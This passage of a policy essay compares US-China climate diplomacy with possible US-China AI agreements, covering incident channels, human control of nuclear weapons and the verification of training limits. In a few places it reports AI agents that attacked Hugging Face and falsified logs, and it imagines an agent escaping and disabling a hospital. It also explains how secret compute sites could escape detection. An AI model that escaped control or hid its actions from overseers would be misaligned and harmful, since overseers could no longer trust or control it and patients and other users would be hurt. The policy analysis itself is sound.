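The United States, Canada and Mexico had been proposing an HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol for four years, and China was among the countries that resisted it. In September 2013 the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a group under the protocol to discuss an amendment, along with costs, safety and financial help, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*. Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It requires most rich countries to cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. China had to freeze its production and use in 2024 and must cut them by 80% by 2045.

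The Kigali Amendment has held up well despite bad relations between the US and China. In December 2020, in the middle of a trade war, Trump signed a law requiring American cuts in hydrofluorocarbons. China accepted the amendment in 2021. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, when Beijing had suspended climate talks with Washington.

### The 2014 announcement and Paris

Obama and Xi made a much broader agreement in Beijing in November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China agreed for the first time to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions, intending to reach it around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then.

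The two presidents announced their targets early mainly in the hope that other countries would do the same before the UN conference in Paris a year later. More than 190 countries adopted the Paris Agreement there, under which each sets its own non-binding target. Wang and Woodroofe (2021), in *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration*, call the three joint statements of the Obama years instrumental in securing the agreement.

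Joanna Lewis, who studies Chinese energy policy at Georgetown University, offered a reason why two countries could achieve what a UN conference could not. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), she said that China speaks for developing countries in UN negotiations and defends their right to emit, but wants to be treated as an equal in direct talks with Washington. If she is right, Beijing's insistence on the UN as the main channel for AI governance may reveal little about what it would accept in direct talks.

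### What happened to emissions

The two countries' promises and results do not match up in the way one would expect if the agreements had driven them.

| Promise | Result so far |
|---|---|
| US emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 (2014) | Missed; they were a little under 20% below |
| Chinese carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 (2014) | They grew by about a fifth in the next ten years and have been roughly flat since 2024, so the peak may come early |
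| About 20% of China's energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 (2014) | Reached around 2025 |
| A Chinese national plan on methane before November 2022 (2021) | Published in November 2023, without an overall target for cutting emissions |
| Targets for 2035 covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases (2023) | Both countries announced one, and the United States then left the Paris Agreement |

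China did better than the United States on the 2014 targets, but its emissions target was easier because it let emissions keep growing for up to 16 years.

In a fact sheet issued at the time, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the White House said it expected China to meet its target because of its economic reforms, its plans to clean up the air and Xi's energy policy. The American target was based on cuts that existing law already allowed. The White House never claimed that diplomacy would be the main reason either country met its target.

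Events in the United States, in which China played little part, support this view. The fact sheet listed a planned regulation, the Clean Power Plan, that would cut power plant emissions by 30% from their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court blocked the regulation in 2016 and it never took effect. Power companies still made cuts of about that size by 2019, because gas, wind and solar power had become cheaper than coal. In August 2022, a week after China suspended the talks, Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

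CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* makes the same point about both countries, that they already have almost all the tools they need and that most of the critical steps are domestic. The agreements may still have had some effect, since a promise to a foreign president gives officials an argument against colleagues who want to build more coal plants, and Paris might have failed if the two largest emitters had stayed out. But nobody can observe what China would have done without the 2014 announcement, and a government that mostly promises what it already plans to do will look reliable even if the agreement changes nothing.

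### Wang Yi's oasis

The Biden administration wanted to protect climate talks with China from other disputes. Jonathan Pershing, senior adviser to Biden's climate envoy John Kerry, told Congress in July 2021 that climate and human rights abuses were things "we can separate out", according to CNN (2021).

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, rejected this in a call with Kerry that September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He wanted the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival.

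Advocates of engagement often hope that agreement on an easy subject will build trust for harder ones. Wang instead treated better relations as the condition for cooperation. The history also gives the advocates' hope little support, because relations were far worse in 2021 than when Obama and Xi announced their climate targets.

Two months after Wang's warning, the two countries still reached a new agreement at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). They agreed to set up a working group that would meet regularly and to hold a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022. China said it would phase down coal use between 2026 and 2030. The working group had produced no concrete results by August 2022, according to Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*.

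On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three cancelled military meetings and five suspended areas of cooperation: returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. Asked about the climate talks a few days later, a ministry spokesperson said the United States should bear all the consequences of the suspension (Xinhua, *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension*, 2022).

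Climate talks were convenient for China to suspend. Kerry had been publicly asking for Chinese action, so cancelling would annoy Washington, and China would notice no harm that year because both countries could carry on with their domestic policies. When one side plainly wants cooperation on a subject more than the other, the other can use it as leverage, however much both stand to gain.

Still, the suspension was short and incomplete. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, kept talking at that year's UN conference in Egypt, without agendas, notes or decisions. CNN (2022) reported that formal talks resumed in mid-November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali. Beijing did not agree to restore the military channels until a year later. The climate talks therefore had some protection, although it took the two presidents to restart them.

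In November 2023 the envoys agreed on the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). Much of it revived promises they had made in Glasgow, including the working group. The most important new commitment was for both countries' 2035 targets to cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. CSIS notes that China had not committed to this before and that the Americans had been asking for it.

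### Washington leaves twice

The longer interruptions came from the American side. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order also covers any other agreement made under the UN climate convention (Lostri 2025, *Trump Signs Order on International Environmental Agreements*). That part of the order does not cover the Kigali Amendment, which belongs to the Montreal Protocol. The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Brazil in late 2025, according to Scientific American.

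In January 2026 the administration said it would leave the climate convention itself, which the United States had ratified in 1992. No other country has said it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

During the Biden years, the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials seriously questioned whether any American climate commitment would last, given how far Democrats and Republicans disagreed. After the United States pulled out, China still kept its own commitment on what its 2035 target would cover. In September 2025, Xi announced that the target would be a cut of 7–10% from peak emissions across all greenhouse gases. Many analysts thought this was far too small for the Paris temperature goal, which the Sunnylands statement had also mentioned.

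China suspended climate talks to punish Washington over a separate dispute. Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement because he objected to climate policy, and he would presumably have done so even if relations with Beijing had been excellent. Keeping an issue separate from Taiwan or trade protects it only against the first kind of interruption. An AI agreement would also face the second kind, since a new president could abandon it for reasons unrelated to China.

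### The Clean Energy Research Center

The US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) is the best precedent for joint technical work on a sensitive subject. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao announced it in November 2009 as a five-year, $150 million programme, with each country due to provide half the money. By 2014 it supported about 1,100 researchers and 88 projects on cleaner coal, efficient buildings and clean vehicles. That year the governments renewed it for 2016 to 2020 and added work on energy and water.

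American participants worried about theft of their inventions, so lawyers from the two countries spent months negotiating rules that everyone had to sign. Americans and Chinese who invented something together would own it together. If participants from only one country invented something, they had to negotiate in good faith to license it to the other side. An international tribunal would settle disputes they could not resolve themselves. Lewis says most research programmes leave such disputes to national courts.

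Lewis's *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (2014) found that the centre had generated new intellectual property, but very little of it came from work involving both Americans and Chinese. Many participants said the centre's intellectual property rules had eased their concerns, but few had tested them. One reason, Lewis's testimony suggests, is that researchers without legal training tend to avoid negotiating over ownership, even when they lose a useful collaboration as a result.

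GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for Congress, reached a similar view two years later. The auditors found that CERC had launched 15 products by the end of 2015, such as software for making buildings more efficient. The Energy Department had set few targets, so they could not judge whether 15 was a good result. The participants they interviewed had no significant complaints about how the department managed the risks, but were still reluctant to share what they knew. The auditors spoke to only ten American participants, mostly companies, and did not treat them as representative.

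Almost all the American firms told Lewis that a big advantage of taking part was help in getting demonstration projects approved in China. So the centre was partly a way into the Chinese market, which an exchange on AI safety would not offer.

CERC was also tiny. US agencies committed about $97 million to all clean energy cooperation with China between 2008 and 2015, while investors put about $103 billion into Chinese renewable energy in 2015 alone. No plausible research success would have measurably changed China's emissions. Advice on regulation may have achieved more for the money. With help from the US Energy Department, China introduced its first energy code for rural homes in 2013, and the department estimated that the code could save up to half the energy used in the homes of 700 million people. The department was assessing its own project, however, and its estimate assumes that builders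 follow the code.

### Why the Montreal Protocol did better

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and it has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that did the most damage to the ozone layer. No climate treaty has been nearly as successful. The economist Scott Barrett explains the difference in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) by asking why a selfish government would join each treaty and then comply with it.

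Part of his answer is that the problem was easier. Chemical companies could make substitutes at a reasonable price. The United States expected the health benefits of its own cuts to exceed their cost many times over, even if no one else acted. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the whole economy depended on fossil fuels, and they had no cheap replacement.

The other part is the Montreal Protocol's ban on members trading the controlled chemicals, or certain products containing them, with countries outside it. Suppose that ten similar countries are deciding whether to join, that joining means a net loss of 6 for each, and that an outsider loses 1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With three members, an outsider loses 3 and stays out. With seven, it loses 7, so it joins, which increases the loss for any country still outside. The treaty therefore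 needs more than six members before the remaining countries do better by joining. To get past this kind of threshold, the negotiators delayed the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use, had ratified it. Later they set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991.

A trade ban works only if members are willing to impose it. Members were willing to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals because their own companies sold the substitutes and gained from shutting outsiders out. A ban on everything made with fossil fuels would have hurt members badly, so outsiders would not have believed the threat. The Kyoto Protocol had no such ban. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was going to miss its target.

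The protocol has also survived cheating in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in foam insulation, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and investigators found Chinese foam factories that admitted using the chemical. Beijing at first disputed how much they had used, then raided factories and tightened inspections, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The case fits the pattern of companies breaking a rule that the central government had accepted but was not enforcing well, and Beijing acted after foreigners produced evidence that it could not easily deny.

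### How far AI resembles climate

A sensor in one country can identify a gas that drifts in from another, but nobody could detect a secret training run this way. The weights of a dangerous model stay on a disk until somebody uses them. Outsiders can see large data centres and their power supply, but not what the computers are doing. A government that suspected its rival of breaking an AI agreement might have to reveal its spies to prove it.

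The incentive to cheat is also stronger in AI. A country that breaks a climate promise gets somewhat cheaper energy, while one that breaks a limit on AI might get better weapons, better spies and a lead over its rival. This is why supporters of containment think in terms of relative gains. Climate cooperation raises that concern too, since Chinese companies came to dominate the manufacture of solar panels and batteries, but a country that lowers its emissions does not become a military threat by doing so.

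These differences make cooperation easier on climate than on AI, so the climate successes are weak evidence that AI agreements would succeed. The interruptions to climate talks are stronger evidence that AI talks could be interrupted too. If Beijing would suspend methane talks because of a visit to Taiwan, it is hard to see why AI talks would be exempt, particularly when officials hold them alongside trade negotiations.

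Suspending the AI dialogue, however, would be a less effective way for China to punish the United States than suspending the climate talks was in 2022. The Americans wanted the climate talks more than the Chinese did, but on AI Beijing has lately been asking for cooperation in public while Washington hesitates. Suspension might also frighten both governments more, at least if they come to rely on the incident channel.

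Barrett's two conditions only partly apply to AI. Frontier models have no general substitute, though a model without the most dangerous abilities may serve most customers just as well, since few want help making a pathogen. Washington already restricts trade in chips, but China can't end the restrictions by joining an agreement, so they give it no reason to accept a rule. Mallaby's proposal to offer AI access to countries that accept common safety rules is closest to Barrett's idea, but it would give the United States and China less reason to follow the rules, because each can make its own AI.

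Interruptions to AI talks would also do more harm. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, so three months without formal talks made no measurable difference to the climate, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed six days. In 2022 Kerry and Xie could keep talking informally because they had worked together for years and knew whom to call. Washington and Beijing have not yet said publicly who would answer the AI line.

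## Which narrow AI agreements could hold

The record of arms control and climate diplomacy suggests five questions to ask about any AI agreement between Washington and Beijing:

1. Does each side gain by complying even if it can't be sure that the other complies? Countries that cut ozone-damaging chemicals did.
2. Would a breach show? The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until its scientists defected.
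3. Does complying cost either side little in the competition? Notices of missile launches have outlived the limits on the missiles.
4. Can each side check the other without learning much else? Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared what they would find out about his own security.
5. Would it survive a political rupture? China suspended climate talks over a visit to Taiwan, while the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan.

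An agreement doesn't have to pass all five tests. The INF treaty was demanding and intrusive, but both sides still destroyed the missiles it banned. The tests also conflict with one another, because closer inspection usually reveals more secrets. They measure only whether an agreement would last, and an agreement might last because it requires nothing of either side.

The table applies them to six candidates. The pledge on human control has two rows because its nuclear and non-nuclear halves get very different ratings. The ratings are judgements, and someone with classified knowledge of either military might change a few.

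| Candidate | Gain if the other cheats? | Would a breach show? | Competitive cost | Secrets at risk | Survives a rupture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision over nuclear use | Yes | No | Very low | None, since nobody inspects | Probably; it needs no meetings |
| Human decision over major military operations | Doubtful | No | Possibly high in a war | None without inspection | Doubtful |
| Warning of serious incidents | Mostly | Only if the incident comes out another way | Low, apart from embarrassment | Some | Doubtful; China has left calls unanswered |
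| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Partly | Yes for published weights, rarely for theft | High for China if it restricts open models | Some | Fairly good, if each side has its own law |
| Exchanging testing methods | Yes, if each learns something | The meetings show, candour doesn't | Low to moderate | Moderate | Poor; meetings are easy to cancel |
| Parallel domestic safety rules | Yes | The rules show, enforcement often doesn't | Low for light rules | Few | Good |
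| Limits on training frontier models | No | Only at large sites | Very high | Many | Poor |

None of these has faced a real rupture yet. The AI dialogue survived November's chip rule, but Beijing had its own reasons to stay calm that week. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said China badly needed to stop further export controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option" for doing so.

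### Human control of weapons

Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons use even if the other had never made it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This shared interest makes the promise fairly robust, even though any use of AI in nuclear command is "really hard to verify", according to Sheena Greitens, a China scholar quoted in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

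Automation still has some appeal, though. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, often called Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American arms control officials, treats the 2024 promise as only a starting point.

A pledge about major military operations is much weaker. Letting machines choose targets faster than people can might win a battle, so a commander who doubts that the enemy will keep the pledge has a reason to break it. The pledge also needs definitions that don't exist. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, and that this work should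 be done before such an error does terrible harm.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has proposed a narrower agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Under it, only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. This looks more durable than the general pledge, because such attacks are presumably rare and planned, so a country would lose little by waiting for a person to approve one. However, the victim would see the attack but couldn't tell whether a person had ordered it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

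### Keeping dangerous models from criminals

Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors could include a promise to protect model weights from theft, which every developer wants to do anyway. It could also include a promise not to publish the weights of dangerous models, but that would disadvantage China far more than the United States.

A breach of the second promise in the table would be the easiest to detect, because anyone could download the model. But one release can undo a lot of restraint elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models.

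MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see that as a way to hold back its industry. They propose that the two countries work on making open models more secure, which nobody yet knows how to do well. The two countries may be able to agree on a limit that covers only a few capabilities. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm before the September talks. Chinese developers would lose fewer customers under a rule confined to building cyberattacks and pathogens than under a general rule on open weights.

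Two countries can't do all of this alone. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that physical security at biological laboratories has to improve worldwide.

### Testing methods and domestic rules

An exchange of testing methods passes the first test as long as each side learns something and gives away little. But it depends on meetings and on the stronger side's willingness to talk. After the September summit, Trump said of AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," CBS News reported. Two months later, Bessent nevertheless expected an exchange of best practices. The governments could start with the subjects on which Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap, such as the reliability of AI systems. These subjects are less sensitive than hacking or biology.

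Parallel domestic rules do best on the five tests, mainly because neither country adopts them as a concession to the other. China's rules on registering and testing models would remain even if Beijing cancelled every meeting. American rules are patchier. The federal licensing system is unofficial and secret, though the Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Such rules can survive a dispute with China, but an election or a lobbying campaign can still undo them, as happened with American climate policy.

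### An AI agent disables a hospital

Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the incident channel to deal mainly with events that cause major physical damage or economic loss, including cases where an AI system knocks out a hospital by mistake. For example, an agent that an American company is testing could escape and lock the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu, forcing surgeons to postpone operations and ambulances to go elsewhere.

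Hospital staff would notice the attack first and would probably suspect criminals seeking a ransom. Chinese investigators might then trace the traffic to American servers while the developer was still unaware of the attack. In July, OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents had falsified logs to hide their activity. Beijing would therefore probably send the first message on the channel, asking about the attack before Washington knew to warn of it.

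The usual model for a US-China channel on AI is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Each government uses them to send notices about its own weapons. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that those governments already had the information they were sending. AI differs because companies, rather than governments, have the information.

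So the American official who received the question would have to find out whose agent it was. Al-Sayed describes American regulation as light, and notes that some of this year's break-ins became known only because companies reported themselves. This is why Paul Triolo wants both countries to require such reports before they rely on a channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers both compulsory reports above a threshold and voluntary ones below it. In the Chengdu case, the law would make the company report the incident at the hospital, and officials might have learned a week earlier, through a voluntary system, that an agent had briefly got out.

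If the agent were Chinese and the hospital were in Ohio, the company might be even less willing to speak up. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026).

The people who have thought about the channel would set the threshold at different points:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Washington would owe Beijing a message as soon as it learned that the agent had got into the hospital's network.
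- On Chan's account, the message would be due when the hospital stopped working.
- Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as one that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". A single hospital might not qualify.

A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it makes each side admit more and could produce too many messages for anyone to read carefully. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose three tiers of use and regular exchanges outside emergencies. Under that system, the break-in could go into a routine notice and the shutdown into an urgent one.

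Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would have an incident reach the two leaders quickly if it affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident affecting one hospital would probably stay with the technical staff whom Triolo wants on each side, at least until patients died.

Existing hotlines are badly suited to this. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the two militaries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice. They suggest that the State Department and CAISI could run the American end of an AI hotline, while China's foreign ministry and its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could run the Chinese end. Officials would still need permission to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants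 to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. It would help to approve a few replies in advance, such as "we have your message and are looking for the source".

Suppose Washington then tells Beijing that a company's agent attacked the hospital by accident. A government that had attacked it on purpose would say the same. Beijing would have no good way to check the motive, but it could check some of the details. If the Americans supplied the agent's network addresses and said they had shut it down at noon, Chinese engineers could see whether the traffic stopped then. Evidence that the same agent had hit American targets would help, and so would a public report by outside investigators.

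An explanation is hard to assess without such details. In October, researchers in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting. That may well be true, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Tencent's own account.

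Elmgren and Koh propose keeping arguments about blame off the channel. This should make it easier for technicians to keep talking, but leaders in Beijing would most want to discuss blame.

### What checking a training limit would take

A limit on training frontier models would address loss of control more directly than anything else in the table, but it would also need by far the most checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that negotiators would ideally ban dangerous AI development itself, but people don't understand the dangers well enough to define it. The paper therefore focuses on verifying that nobody uses AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude computers too small for such runs and then check the rest.

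*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing, and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. An agreement with China would also need inspectors in the Chinese factories that supply Huawei, which Beijing might find harder to accept than visits to data centres. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but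 that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

Inspectors could check what a known data centre is doing by using cameras and measuring its power use and network traffic. They could also rerun part of a training job the developer had declared and compare the results. This would reveal a false declaration but could also disclose the developer's code and data, so researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that would disclose less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines several such methods in six layers. If no other method worked, inspectors could insist that the owner switch off the power and keep it off.

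| Task | Tools that exist | Only proposals so far |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Sales records, export licences, public estimates of ownership | An international register that follows every chip from the factory |
| Check their use | Inspectors, cameras and power meters, though not yet under any US-China AI agreement | Treaty monitoring built into or attached to chips; private proofs of training; chips that stop without a renewed licence |
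| Find hidden sites | Satellite images, building permits, informants | Routine access to a rival's electricity records; agreed protection for whistleblowers |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at hidden sites. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A program that searched satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

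How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the proposals would ban training runs above some number of operations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. If each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach 10^27, so a developer would have little reason to cheat that way. The same site would reach 10^25 in a month and 10^24 in three days. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10^27 in under ten months. It is therefore fairly easy to check that developers who aren't hiding obey a high limit, but not a low one. But developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, so the limit would have to fall over time to prevent the same abilities.

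Koopmanschap and Barten's paper is optimistic in that it leaves out legal and political obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those obstacles are currently large. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

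### Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

As the table shows, the obvious objection to narrow agreements is that the ones most likely to last require the least. A hotline, for example, doesn't stop an AI agent from escaping, and the agreement aimed most directly at runaway AI does worst. The Center for American Progress similarly called a reported American proposal for AI companies to police themselves and share information about attacks insufficient after the July incidents. Leaders can also present a weak agreement as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

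Supporters reply that governments need offices, shared terms and practice before they can manage anything harder. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some confidence.

The Cold War offers some support for this. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect in 1990, with new verification methods. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a more ambiguous case. They have carried notices for several treaties, but the two governments agreed to create them only three months before signing the INF treaty, which they had been negotiating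 for years, so the centers can't have done much to bring it about.

The Chinese evidence is thinner. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the two countries' 1998 agreement on military safety at sea as a model, because it shows that they can keep a narrow dialogue going when meetings are regular and useful. In the proposed AI dialogue, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set rules for warnings and review incidents. But in 28 years the talks on safety at sea have not led to any limit on either navy, and Beijing has cancelled meetings when it was angry.

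The United States and China may also have less time than the United States and the Soviet Union did. Nine years passed between the hotline of 1963 and the first limits on missiles, while Amodei warned in September of a possible catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, the two governments can't wait for each small success before they start researching how to verify a training limit. They can do that research without accepting a limit now.

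The reply is stronger for some easy agreements than for others. The 2024 nuclear statement created no office and defined no terms, and in May 2026 CNAS (2026) was still urging the governments to move the subject to working-level experts. A properly run incident channel would leave more in place, because the governments would have to define an incident, make companies report and train people to answer. A training limit would need similar definitions, reports and staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process".
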